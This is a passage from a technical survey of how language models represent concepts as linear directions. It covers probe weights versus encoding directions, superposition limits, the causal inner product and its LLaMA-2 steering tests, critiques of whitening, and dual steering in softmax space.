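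A change of coordinates can remove the difference between the two vectors. If we use f₁ and f₂ as the coordinates, the encoding direction and the reader for f₁ both become (1, 0), and their cosine rises from 0.8 to 1, even though the activations contain the same information as before. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on the coordinates as well as on the concept.

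### Recovering the encoding direction from a probe

Neuroscientists faced this problem with classifiers of brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier removes the heartbeat by subtracting the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1). A surgeon who used large weights to locate the brain function would wrongly conclude that both channels record it. In another example, the best classifier gives a channel with no information about the class twice the weight of the only informative channel.

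Haufe and colleagues call the reading weights a filter and the encoding direction a pattern. They derive a rule for getting from one to the other. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations and w is a reader, then

a = Cw / Var(w·h).

The numerator is the covariance of each coordinate with the reader's output. A coordinate that only cancels noise gets a large weight in w but has zero covariance with the output, so its entry in a is zero.

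In the example, let f₁ and f₂ be independent with variance 1. The covariance matrix is then C = a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ, with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying it by b₁ gives

Cb₁ = (1.36 − 0.36, 0.48 − 0.48) = (1, 0) = a₁.

The variance of b₁·h is 1, so no rescaling is necessary. The same calculation for b₂ returns (0.6, 0.8), which is a₂.

The rule gives a different answer if the concepts are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, applying it to b₁ alone returns a₁ + 0.5a₂ = (1.3, 0.4), and adding that vector would raise f₂ by 0.5 along with f₁. Haufe and colleagues' matrix version converts several readers at once and corrects for correlations between their outputs, but it requires a reader for every correlated concept, and researchers may not know which concepts are correlated.

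For a concept with two values, the difference-in-means vector is proportional to the covariance between the activation and the label, so it estimates the encoding direction without a probe. But if the Spanish texts in the dataset are also more formal, the vector includes some formality. Using parallel text helps avoid this.

A reader and its pattern point in the same direction when multiplying the reader by C changes only its length. This holds for every reader only if C is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that activations vary equally in all directions. Haufe and colleagues give uncorrelated channels as the condition, but the channels must also have equal variances. If two uncorrelated channels have variances 4 and 1, the reader (1, 1) has a pattern proportional to (4, 1). *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026)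 states the equal-variance condition for probes on neural networks and treats the difference in means as the pattern.

Language models can be far from meeting this condition. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* applies Haufe's rule to 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The recovered patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the difference in means, while the probe weights had similarities of 0.30 and 0.23 with the patterns. The algebra gives a value close to 0.99 for any probe that classifies well, so that result is weak evidence that either vector steers. The lower similarities are more informative because they show how far ordinary probe weights can be from the direction in which the two classes differ.

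*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tests this more directly in image classifiers. It uses pairs of images that differ only in the concept, such as skin photographs with and without a timestamp, and takes the resulting shift in activations as the true direction. Across three datasets and all the convolutional layers of the network VGG16, patterns aligned better with this shift than filters did, but filters separated the two groups of images better.

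How a researcher trains the probe also affects the size of the gap. Many probes, including RAPTOR, have a penalty on large weights. For a least-squares probe with penalty λ, the weights for f₁ in the example are

w = (C + λI)⁻¹a₁.

With λ = 0 this is b₁. With λ = 1 it is about (0.45, −0.13), which has a cosine of 0.96 with a₁, and its direction approaches that of a₁ as λ grows. A larger λ makes the probe cancel less of f₂, so the probe works better as a displacement but reads the concept less exactly. Simulations by Haufe and colleagues with 64 channels show the same trend. The correlation with the true pattern was 0.44 for unpenalized weights and 0.76 for weights with a penalty on their squared length. Applying the rule to either set of weights raised the correlation to at least 0.96.

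### Linear representation and linear accessibility

The example has as many dimensions as concepts, which makes exact reading possible. A language model probably has far more concepts than dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two claims that need not both hold in that case. Linear representation means the activation is a weighted sum of encoding directions, h = f₁a₁ + … + fₘaₘ. Linear accessibility means each concept i also has a reader bᵢ for which bᵢ·h differs from fᵢ by less than some tolerance ε. *Toy Models of Superposition* presented linear accessibility as a consequence of linear representation.

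The reader's output is

bᵢ·h = fᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ fⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), with the sum running over all other concepts j.

The first term should equal fᵢ. The sum is interference from other concepts. When there are more concepts than dimensions, this interference can't be zero for every reading vector, but it can stay small if each text involves only a few concepts. If there are m concepts and at most k are active at once, the number of dimensions d that a network needs depends on how it recovers the concepts.

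- A nonlinear decoder can search for a small set of concepts that together account for the activation. It needs a number of dimensions of the order k log(m/k), a classical result from the field of compressed sensing.
- For linear readers, Garg and colleagues prove that a number of the order k² log m is enough, and that no arrangement can do with fewer than the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k).

A simple construction gives the sufficient number of dimensions, d. If we choose the encoding directions at random and use each one as its own reader, the largest overlap between any two directions falls below μ once d is of the order (log m)/μ². If up to k concepts interfere and each contributes less than ε/k, the total error is less than ε. Setting μ = ε/k gives d of the order k²(log m)/ε². The lower limit is harder to prove because the proof must cover arrangements where readers and encoding directions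 differ.

For a million concepts, the formula for nonlinear decoding, k log(m/k), gives 115 when 10 concepts are active and 921 when 100 are active. The formula for linear reading, k² log m, gives about 1,400 and 138,000. These aren't actual layer sizes, because the formulas omit constants, but they show that ten times as many active concepts require about 8 times as many dimensions with nonlinear decoding and 100 times as many with linear reading. In both cases, the total number of concepts can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. Linear reading mainly limits how many can be active together, to roughly the square root of d instead of roughly d, ignoring logarithms.

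A network could therefore represent a concept linearly, so that adding aᵢ raises fᵢ by exactly 1, and still have no linear reader that is accurate on every input. Requiring only a yes-or-no answer instead of an exact value doesn't remove the quadratic growth. But the theorems are about readers that must work for every possible combination of k concepts, including those where all the interference has the same sign. Interference often partly cancels on ordinary text, so a probe may do much better on a test set than in the worst case.

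Garg and colleagues also show how far apart a reader and its encoding direction can be. Let c₁, …, cₘ, p and q be unit vectors that are very nearly orthogonal to one another, and set

aᵢ = cᵢ + 3p and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3q.

Each reader bᵢ gives almost 1 on its own encoding direction aᵢ and almost 0 on the others, so reading works. But the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is only about 0.1, while the cosine between the encoding directions of two different concepts is about 0.9. Adding aᵢ raises concept i by about 1 and leaves the rest almost unchanged. Adding bᵢ raises concept i by about 10 and every other concept by about 9, so it would be useless for steering concept i alone.

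Such extreme cases require long vectors. An exact reader satisfies bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, so the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is 1/(‖aᵢ‖‖bᵢ‖). When both vectors have length 1, their directions coincide. In the example with Spanish and formality, a₁ has length 1 and b₁ has length 1.25, so the cosine is 0.8.

### What later layers do with the direction

The difference between the vector that reads a concept and the direction that encodes it is geometric, and a researcher can estimate it from enough activations. The encoding direction also differs from whatever the later layers respond to, but the researcher can't determine the size of that difference from activations alone.

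Two networks could be identical up to the layer with Spanish and formality, after which the first computes b₁·h and the second computes b₂·h. The first network's output then depends only on f₁, and the second's only on f₂. On every input, both networks have the same activations at that layer, and therefore the same covariance matrix, probes and encoding directions. Yet adding a₁ to h raises the first network's output by 1 and has no effect on the second's. No analysis of these activations could predict this difference, because it comes entirely from the later weights.

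Those weights also determine which vector has side effects. Suppose the later layers of a third network measure Spanish by a₁·h and formality by a₂·h. Both measures are inexact. Adding a₁ raises the first measure by 1 and the second by 0.6. Adding b₁ raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, because b₁ is orthogonal to a₂. So b₁, the exact reader, is the cleaner steering vector in this network. The right vector to add depends on how the later layers read the activation, which may differ from the most accurate way to read it.

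Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use the name "predict/control discrepancy" for cases where the best vector for predicting a behavior isn't the best one for steering it. They suggest that attention could cause such cases by storing the same concept more than once. In their hypothetical example, an attention layer adds information about the previous token to the current one:

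t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁.

If v encodes a token's toxicity before this layer, then after the layer v encodes the current token's toxicity and Av encodes the previous token's. A researcher who probes only the last token of each prompt, say a harmless function word, may find Av, which correctly encodes the previous token's toxicity. But if later layers base the next word more on the current token, subtracting Av will do little to make the text less toxic. The best intervention would probably subtract c₁v + c₂Av, with different weights on the two copies, and finding those weights takes experiments. Wattenberg and Viégas call their analysis speculative and propose this mechanism as plausible, without testing it on a trained model.

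A model may also encode a concept that it doesn't need for its task, like the phrase boundaries in BERT. Fel and colleagues measure whether a model relies on a concept by changing the activation along the concept's direction and recording how the output changes. Because this test involves the model's later layers, it could show whether a résumé-screening model's score depends on the applicant's gender. The computations after most layers are too complicated to write down, but after the final layer only the unembedding vectors and the softmax function remain.

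## Embedding and unembedding representations and the causal inner product

Because this last step is simple, Park and colleagues can define a reading vector for a concept from pairs of words and a writing vector for the same concept from pairs of contexts. They then derive a matrix that converts the reading vector into the writing vector.

### Pairs of words

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a hidden variable W that depends on the context and influences the next token Y. For the concept male⇒female, W = 0 might give "king" and W = 1 "queen", with everything else about the word unchanged. They call the two outputs, Y(0) and Y(1), a counterfactual pair. "Man" and "woman" are another pair for the same concept. They assume that the token determines the concept's value, so that "king" always means W = 0.

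Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values has an output. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover the four combinations of male⇒female and English⇒French, so these two are causally separable. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because they can't vary independently.

A concept has an unembedding representation γ_W if the unembedding vectors of every counterfactual pair differ by a positive multiple of it:

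γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = kγ_W, with k > 0.

This is a strict form of the old observation about "king" and "queen". The direction and its sign must be the same for every pair, though the factor k may vary.

The first theorem connects γ_W to measurement. The log-odds between any two tokens equal λ(x)·(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))), as the softmax formula showed, and putting kγ_W in place of the difference gives

log [P(Y(1) | x) / P(Y(0) | x)] = k λ(x)·γ_W.

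A single direction therefore measures the concept for every pair, including "king" and "queen" and "roi" and "reine". It measures the concept's value in the model's choice of next word, which can differ from its value in the text so far. If a French sentence ends with "and the Spanish for this is", a good French⇒Spanish direction should indicate Spanish.

A trained probe's weights also reflect correlations in its training texts. If the French texts are disproportionately about men, some of the male⇒female direction enters the weights of a probe for language. γ_W comes from the vocabulary alone, so those texts don't affect it. For this reason, Park and colleagues suggest that it might be viewed as an ideal probe. But word pairs can introduce their own correlations. One of the pairs Park and colleagues use for French⇒German is "ami" and "Freund", which differ in capitalization as well as language.

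### Pairs of contexts

For the writing vector, the starting point is a pair of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Let λ₀ and λ₁ be their embeddings. The change from "he" to "she" should make female words more likely to follow and leave every separable concept alone. Park and colleagues express this as two conditions, which are equivalent to

P(W = 1 | λ₁) > P(W = 1 | λ₀), and P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀) for every concept Z that is causally separable from W.

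The concept has an embedding representation λ_W if λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ_W for every pair of embeddings λ₀ and λ₁ that meets both conditions.

A lemma then relates the two kinds of representation:

λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0.

To prove it, we apply the measurement theorem to both contexts. Moving from λ₀ to λ₁ changes the log-odds for W by k(λ₁ − λ₀)·γ_W, and the first condition requires this to be positive. The same move changes the log-odds for Z by a multiple of (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ_Z, and the second condition requires this to be zero.

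If there are enough concepts, the lemma also implies that their reading vectors determine the writing vector of W up to its length. In d dimensions, suppose that d − 1 concepts are each causally separable from W and that their unembedding representations form a basis together with γ_W. Each concept Z gives one equation, λ_W·γ_Z = 0. The solutions of all d − 1 equations lie on a single line, and the inequality picks out one direction along it.

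The second theorem concerns intervention. If we add cλ_W to an embedding, the log-odds for W become

kλ·γ_W + ck λ_W·γ_W,

which rises in a straight line with c. The log-odds for Z don't change, because λ_W·γ_Z is zero. So adding the male⇒female vector should make "queen" steadily more likely relative to "king" while "King" keeps the same odds against "king".

Applying this theorem requires λ_W, which is hard to estimate directly because prompts that differ in exactly one respect are hard to find. Word pairs are much easier to collect, so Park and colleagues look for a way to compute λ_W from γ_W.

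### Why training fixes no inner product

Converting a reading vector into a displacement takes an inner product, and one might hope that training singles one out. Park and colleagues show that it doesn't. Take any invertible matrix A and any constant vector β, replace every unembedding γ with Aγ + β, and replace every embedding λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ. The logit of each token becomes

λ·γ + λ·A⁻¹β.

The extra term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and the probabilities don't change. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so its value is the same for both versions. But the angle between two unembedding directions can differ between the versions, so the objective is no reason to expect ordinary cosines to be meaningful.

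Park and colleagues therefore add a principle of their own, that causally separable concepts should be orthogonal. They call any inner product with this property a causal inner product. It can be written as

⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀMv

for some symmetric positive definite matrix M. The conversion then takes one multiplication:

λ_W = Mγ_W.

The ordinary dot product of Mγ_W with γ_W is ⟨γ_W, γ_W⟩_C, which is positive, and its dot product with any separable γ_Z is ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩_C, which is zero by definition. These are the two conditions of the lemma, and with enough concepts only the embedding representation satisfies them.

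In the earlier example with Spanish and formality, the encoding directions play the part of λ and the exact readers the part of γ:

λ₁ = a₁ = (1, 0), λ₂ = a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), γ₁ = b₁ = (1, −0.75), γ₂ = b₂ = (0, 1.25).

Under the ordinary dot product, the two readers have a cosine of −0.6, although the concepts can vary independently. Let M be the matrix with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), which Haufe's rule used to turn each reader into its own writer, so that Mb₁ = a₁ and Mb₂ = a₂. Under the causal inner product defined by M, the readers are orthogonal, since b₁·Mb₂ = b₁·a₂ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. If we change coordinates with A = M^½, the reader and the writer of each concept become the same vector, and the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues call the result a unified representation.

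### Estimating the matrix from the vocabulary

In the example, M was easy to find because the encoding directions were known. In a real model, one could in principle estimate the unembedding directions of thousands of concepts and solve for a matrix that makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible and estimate M from the vocabulary instead.

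They assume that for a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are independent whenever W and Z are causally separable. For example, learning that a randomly drawn word is French tells you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The word has to be drawn from the vocabulary because in running text, French words might well refer to men more often. The proof needs only zero correlation, which is weaker than independence.

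Suppose there are d mutually separable concepts whose unembedding directions form a basis. Let G be the matrix with these directions as its columns, each scaled to length 1 under the causal inner product. Orthogonality means GᵀMG = I, and therefore

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

The assumption about random tokens says that for two different concepts i and j

0 = Cov(λᵢ·γ, λⱼ·γ) = λᵢᵀ Cov(γ) λⱼ.

Since λᵢ = Mγᵢ, the matrix GᵀM Cov(γ) MG has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. Calling it D⁻¹ and using MG = (Gᵀ)⁻¹, we get

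Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.

If D is the identity, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹. This gives the form that Park and colleagues use in practice:

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ and λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.

The matrix M in the example has this form for a vocabulary of four words, one for each combination of French or Spanish with informal or formal, with unembedding vectors ±b₁ ± b₂. The covariance matrix of these vectors has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125), and its inverse is M.

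Haufe's rule uses the same matrix in this example only by coincidence. Haufe's matrix comes from the activations on a set of texts, while Cov(γ) comes from the model's weights. If the two concepts are correlated in the texts, Haufe's rule for a single reader mixes them. But the inverse covariance of the four-word vocabulary still sends b₁ to (1, 0), because the vocabulary contains every combination of the two concepts equally often.

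The matrix D is a free choice. A symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, and making d concepts orthogonal imposes only d(d − 1)/2 conditions, so d numbers remain free. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them and set D to the identity. For the basis concepts, the choice affects the length of each writing vector but not its direction. It matters more for a concept that combines several of them. In the example, the direction b₁ + b₂ has a cosine of 0.71 with b₁ under M. Weighting the second concept four times as heavily gives another valid causal inner product, under which the cosine is 0.45. A similarity of zero between basis concepts is therefore meaningful for any D, but the sizes of other similarities are partly a matter of convention.

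The derivation makes the strong assumption that there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, which means 4,096 for LLaMA-2-7B, the model in the main tests. Under the strict definition, even ordinary concepts can be hard to combine. For example, it is unclear which four words would express the combinations of male⇒female and present⇒past.

### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2-7B. Twenty-two came from a standard set of word analogies, including noun⇒plural, country⇒capital and relations between verb forms. Four were pairs of languages, and the last was frequent⇒infrequent, with pairs such as "bad" and "terrible". Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which excluded "princess" because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". Each concept had between 4 pairs (pronoun⇒possessive) and 63 (noun⇒plural), with 11 for male⇒female. A single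 token can still be ambiguous. The French word "est" is also a piece of "estuary" and "estrogen", and all these uses share one unembedding vector.

They estimated γ_W as the average difference over all pairs for a concept. To test whether the pairs share a direction, they left out one pair at a time, computed γ_W from the rest and projected the left-out pair's difference onto it. They compared these projections with those of 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs were much better aligned with γ_W than the random ones. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". This relation may be too varied, since a bus has many parts besides seats, whereas Austria's only capital is Vienna.

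The causal inner product of most pairs of concepts was close to zero. The larger values were mostly within groups of related concepts, such as the verb forms and the languages. Capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters. Some of the overlap between language pairs arises because they share a language. Even if English, French and German had orthogonal directions of equal length, English⇒French and French⇒German would have a cosine of −0.5, because French is added in the first and subtracted in the second.

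The ordinary dot product did surprisingly well on LLaMA-2, where it also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal. But it gave frequent⇒infrequent a large overlap with many unrelated concepts, and the causal inner product reduced this overlap. On Gemma-2B, a newer model, the causal inner product still captured the semantic structure, but the ordinary dot product did not. Park and colleagues think the dot product may have failed because Gemma uses the same vectors for input tokens and unembeddings. This comparison is a good example of Lee and colleagues' warning that findings about one model's embedding space may not carry over to its successors.

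Park and colleagues estimated the French⇒Spanish direction from only 35 word pairs and tested it on 218 French and 214 Spanish passages from Wikipedia. It separated the two languages even though the passages weren't translations of each other and so differed in subject matter.

For the intervention test, they had ChatGPT write contexts that should end in "king" and kept 15 for which "king" was LLaMA-2's most probable next word. They then added αλ_W with α between 0 and 0.4. The male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" almost unchanged. The lower⇒upper vector raised the log-odds of "King" instead, with little change for "queen", and the French⇒Spanish vector had little effect on either. The table gives the two most probable next tokens for three of the contexts as the male⇒female vector grows.

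| α | "Long live the" | "The prince matured and eventually became the" | "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | king, King | king, em | king, monarch |
| 0.1 | Queen, queen | king, em | king, monarch |
| 0.2 | queen, Queen | em, r | her, monarch |
| 0.3 | queen, Queen | queen, em | woman, queen |
| 0.4 | queen, Queen | queen, woman | woman, queen |

All three contexts end up with female words, but the results are not perfectly clean. After "Long live the", "Queen" is more probable than "queen" at 0.1 but less probable at 0.2. Those two tokens differ only in capitalization, so an exact male⇒female vector would not have changed their relative odds. In the last column, Park and colleagues count "her" as a female word, but it was already the fourth most probable token before steering, when it probably stood for the start of "hereditary". The vector may have promoted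 it because the same token is also a pronoun.

### What the final layer guarantees

These intervention results are less independent of the earlier ones than they look. Adding αλ_C to an embedding changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by

αλ_C·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α⟨γ_C, γ(queen) − γ(king)⟩_C.

The context x doesn't appear in this formula, so the shift is the same for all 15 contexts and can be computed from the unembedding vectors without running the model. Up to the factor α, it is the same kind of projection that Park and colleagues used to test whether word pairs share a direction. If the pairs share a direction, the intervention must raise the target log-odds. Only the ranking of tokens over the whole vocabulary depends on the context.

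A further check in the paper has a similar problem. Park and colleagues confirm on all 32,000 tokens that λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are uncorrelated for separable concepts, as their assumption requires. But with M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the covariance of these two quantities is

γ_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_Z = ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩_C,

which is the number they had already reported as the similarity between the two concepts. The check couldn't have failed for any pair that was nearly orthogonal in the earlier test.

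Two other findings are empirical. Word pairs for the same concept point in similar directions, which the architecture doesn't require. The side effects on other word pairs are small, and their size depends on how close ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩_C is to zero.

Neither finding extends automatically to earlier layers. The log-odds are linear in the final embedding by construction, so an intervention there can always change the log-odds of a concept with a nonzero γ_W. Even adding γ_W itself would raise the target log-odds, though with more side effects. M contains no information about the nonlinear layers that follow an intervention in the middle of a model. Park and colleagues don't address intermediate-layer activations and leave that extension to future work.

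### Orthogonality where it should be absent

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory from contrasts such as male⇒female to features without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. They predicted that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and that the members of a category form a simplex (a triangle generalized to more dimensions). They tested these predictions on Gemma-2B using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy.

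The sharpest criticism of both papers came from *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), which reran the published code on categories for which the theory makes no such predictions. One set was emotions. Because joy and sadness are opposites, the critics expected words for joy to have negative scores along the sadness direction, but the scores were spread around zero, much like those for unrelated animal categories. Another set was nonsense categories of about a hundred random words each, which also gave orthogonal directions and simplices. So did the animal categories after the critics replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers.

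The critics blame the multiplication by Cov(γ)^(−½), known as whitening, which equalizes the variance of the unembedding vectors in every direction. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all token vectors exactly orthogonal. In the critics' example the vocabulary is the letters a to f. They declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and a to be a special kind of blegg called a "lant". If the vector for a category is the average of its members, then

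blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and lant − blegg = (2a − b − c)/3.

The dot product of these two vectors is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. The made-up hierarchy therefore has exactly the orthogonality predicted for "animal" and "mammal", even if the model has no representation of "blegg".

Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make every pair of tokens orthogonal. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In d dimensions, their cosines have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for LLaMA-2-7B. We would therefore expect a cosine near zero for two concepts chosen at random, so finding one provides little evidence that the concepts are causally separable.

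The emotions are a less decisive case than the nonsense categories, because Park and colleagues' theory doesn't treat joy and sadness as separable, so its prediction of orthogonality doesn't apply to them. Steering both ways is also still possible when opposites look orthogonal, contrary to the critics' argument, because adding the difference vector joy − sadness raises the score for joy and lowers the score for sadness. The emotions do show that a causal inner product near zero can't identify separable concepts, because a pair that isn't separable can have one too.

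A reader who commented on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raised a different objection to the ablation. The mammal words helped determine both axes of the plot of mammals and animals, so they would land in the upper right corner whatever the model had learned. The nonsense categories reproduce the plot for the same reason. On this reading, the ablation is less evidence about whitening than evidence that the original plot was a weak test.

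The critics' result is partly good for steering. The side effect of λ_W on the odds of a word pair for Z is proportional to ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩_C, so if almost everything is almost orthogonal, most individual side effects are small. Whitening can be a sensible way to compute a steering vector even if it gives no information about which concepts are separable.

### Looking at the exceptions

If cosine similarities near zero are easy to get by chance, the evidence has to come from the nonzero ones. In slides for their 2025 paper, Park, Choe and colleagues compare the cosine similarities between WordNet features with the distances between those features in the hierarchy and with the similarities of shuffled vectors. This is a better comparison than a plot of one category, because shuffled vectors would also be nearly orthogonal but wouldn't be expected to be more similar for features that are close in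 the hierarchy.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, apply the same reasoning to languages. They estimated a direction for each of the 28 pairs formed by four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They grant that whitening in many dimensions can alone produce near-orthogonality, so they look at which directions deviate from it. Most pairs of directions with no language in common were close to orthogonal, and the deviations tended to follow known relationships between languages. For instance, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish text, while German⇒English largely didn't. Random vectors wouldn't produce that pattern. Their finding that the four languages of a family form a tetrahedron is weaker evidence, because almost any four points do.

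Their steering results also show that a shift in log-odds may have little effect on generated text. Adding a language vector shifted the odds between translated words as expected, which must happen at the last layer if the pairs share a direction. But control over generated text remained limited and depended heavily on tokenization and context, so a model with the right geometry for single words can still fail to write a Spanish paragraph when steered towards Spanish.

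Two other papers offer evidence on whether the geometry is real. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on a model's unembedding matrix found no meaningful features unless the matrix was whitened first. This supports whitening, but whitening may help the autoencoder only because it keeps a few high-variance directions from dominating. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds hierarchical structure in language models and in word2vec, a much simpler set of word vectors, where principal components separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. It traces the structure to how often words appear near one another and concludes that the structure doesn't require exactly orthogonal concept directions. If so, the critics are wrong to treat the hierarchy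 as an artifact, but the theory of separable concepts doesn't explain it.

### From word pairs to prompts

Relying on single tokens excludes many of the concepts people most want to steer. No pair of tokens differs only in truthfulness, since a claim like "The earth is flat" is false as a whole sentence. Pairs can also be ambiguous. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in sex, first letter and rank in a deck of cards.

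Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, replace the word pairs with pairs of prompts. They record the difference δᵢ between the activations for the two prompts in each pair. They assume that there is a "canonical" space, modeled on the unified space of Park and colleagues, and that a matrix Ψ maps activations into it. In that space, they scale each difference to length 1 and treat the results as samples from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the analogue of a bell curve on a sphere. Its density at a unit vector u is proportional to

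exp(κμ·u),

where μ is the average direction and κ controls how tightly the samples cluster around it. The direction μ represents the concept. Its maximum-likelihood estimate points along the sum of the samples, and mapping this sum back to the activation space gives

λ_W ∝ Ψ⁻¹ Σ Ψδᵢ/‖Ψδᵢ‖ = Σ δᵢ/‖Ψδᵢ‖.

This is a difference-in-means vector in which each pair gets its own weight. Activation differences are already displacements, so there is no reading vector to convert.

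Nguyen and Leng tried two versions, one with Ψ as the identity and one with Ψ = Cov(γ)^½. For truthfulness and for utility (which of two scenarios is preferable), both gave almost the same direction as an ordinary difference in means, particularly from the middle layers onwards. They attribute this to the unembedding matrices of the LLaMA-2 chat models, which stretch most directions by similar amounts. That would also explain why the ordinary dot product worked so well for Park and colleagues on LLaMA-2. A second reason for the agreement is that Ψ and its inverse cancel everywhere in the formula except in the weights, so the choice of geometry can change only how much each pair counts. Comparing the two versions is therefore a weak test of whether the causal inner product matters.

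They repeated the king and queen experiment at the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B, with the same 15 contexts. Their vectors for male⇒female and lower⇒upper shifted the log-odds in the intended directions, and the French⇒Spanish vector changed them very little. Vectors from principal component analysis shifted the log-odds the wrong way. This comparison may be unfair, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and the vectors might have worked if multiplied by −1.

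They also used their directions to read from a model's activations which answer to a question is true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, accuracy averaged 62.3% over three sizes of LLaMA-2, compared with 60.7% for principal components. The gain is small but appeared at every size. They use one vector for both reading and steering, whereas Park and colleagues' reading and steering vectors coincide only in the unified space. This difference may matter little in LLaMA-2, because its unembedding covariance is close to a multiple of the identity. It could matter more in a model like Gemma-2B.

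### From log-odds to probabilities

The intervention theorem covers only the odds between the two words of a pair, so steering can still greatly change the probabilities of other words. Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 0.6, "friend" 0.3 and "mother" 0.1. A steering vector multiplies the odds of "mother" against "father" by six, as intended, but also multiplies the odds of "friend" against "father" by four. The new probabilities are 0.25 for "father", 0.25 for "mother" and 0.5 for "friend". "Mother" and "father" are now equally likely, but the most likely word is "friend", which is unrelated to the male-female concept.

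Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, raise this objection to the earlier work, of which Park, Choe and Veitch were also the authors. They call adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch", and they propose to add the weights in the dual space. For the softmax, the dual coordinate of an embedding λ is

φ(λ) = E[γ | λ],

the average of all unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. Dual steering with a probe β sets φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ and then finds the embedding that has this dual coordinate. For a small step of size ε, this means solving

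Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ.

The solution has the same form as λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, but its covariance weights each token by its current probability instead of counting the whole vocabulary equally. This covariance depends on the context and changes during steering, so no single fixed vector works.

Park, Nief and colleagues prove that, among all embeddings that give the probe a chosen score, dual steering reaches the one whose output distribution is closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P₀‖P), if a minimum exists. It also changes everything other than the target concept as little as possible, under the further assumption that the model's distribution factors into a choice of concept value and a choice of everything else. For example, "father" and "mother" would share one block of probability, while "friend" would have its own. The theorem also requires a probe that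 gives the correct probability of the concept at every embedding, including those far from any training text, which they acknowledge is a stringent requirement.

In practice the covariance matrix often has no inverse. When the model is nearly certain of the next word, only a few tokens contribute to the matrix, which may then contain no variation along the concept. The method adds a small multiple of the identity to the matrix and takes many short steps, recomputing the covariance at each step.

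They compared dual steering with ordinary addition on the language model Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. In one example, they steered from the base form of verbs to the third person after the text "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Ordinary addition reached the same score for the concept, but along the way it gave much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". Across the concepts they tested, dual steering better preserved the distribution over everything else.

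Ordinary addition worked best when the vector was a difference between mean embeddings. For several concepts, adding this vector kept the total probability of the relevant word pairs roughly constant and changed the rest of the distribution little, although the ranking of unrelated words could still shift. One would expect this, since a difference between means is already a displacement.

Dual steering still operates only on the vector that enters the softmax. Extending the theory to earlier layers requires other tools, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) shows for reading concepts. The paper studies hierarchies at intermediate layers and includes multi-token names such as Babe Ruth (a baseball player), which have no unembedding vector of their own.

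## Concepts that can be read but not steered

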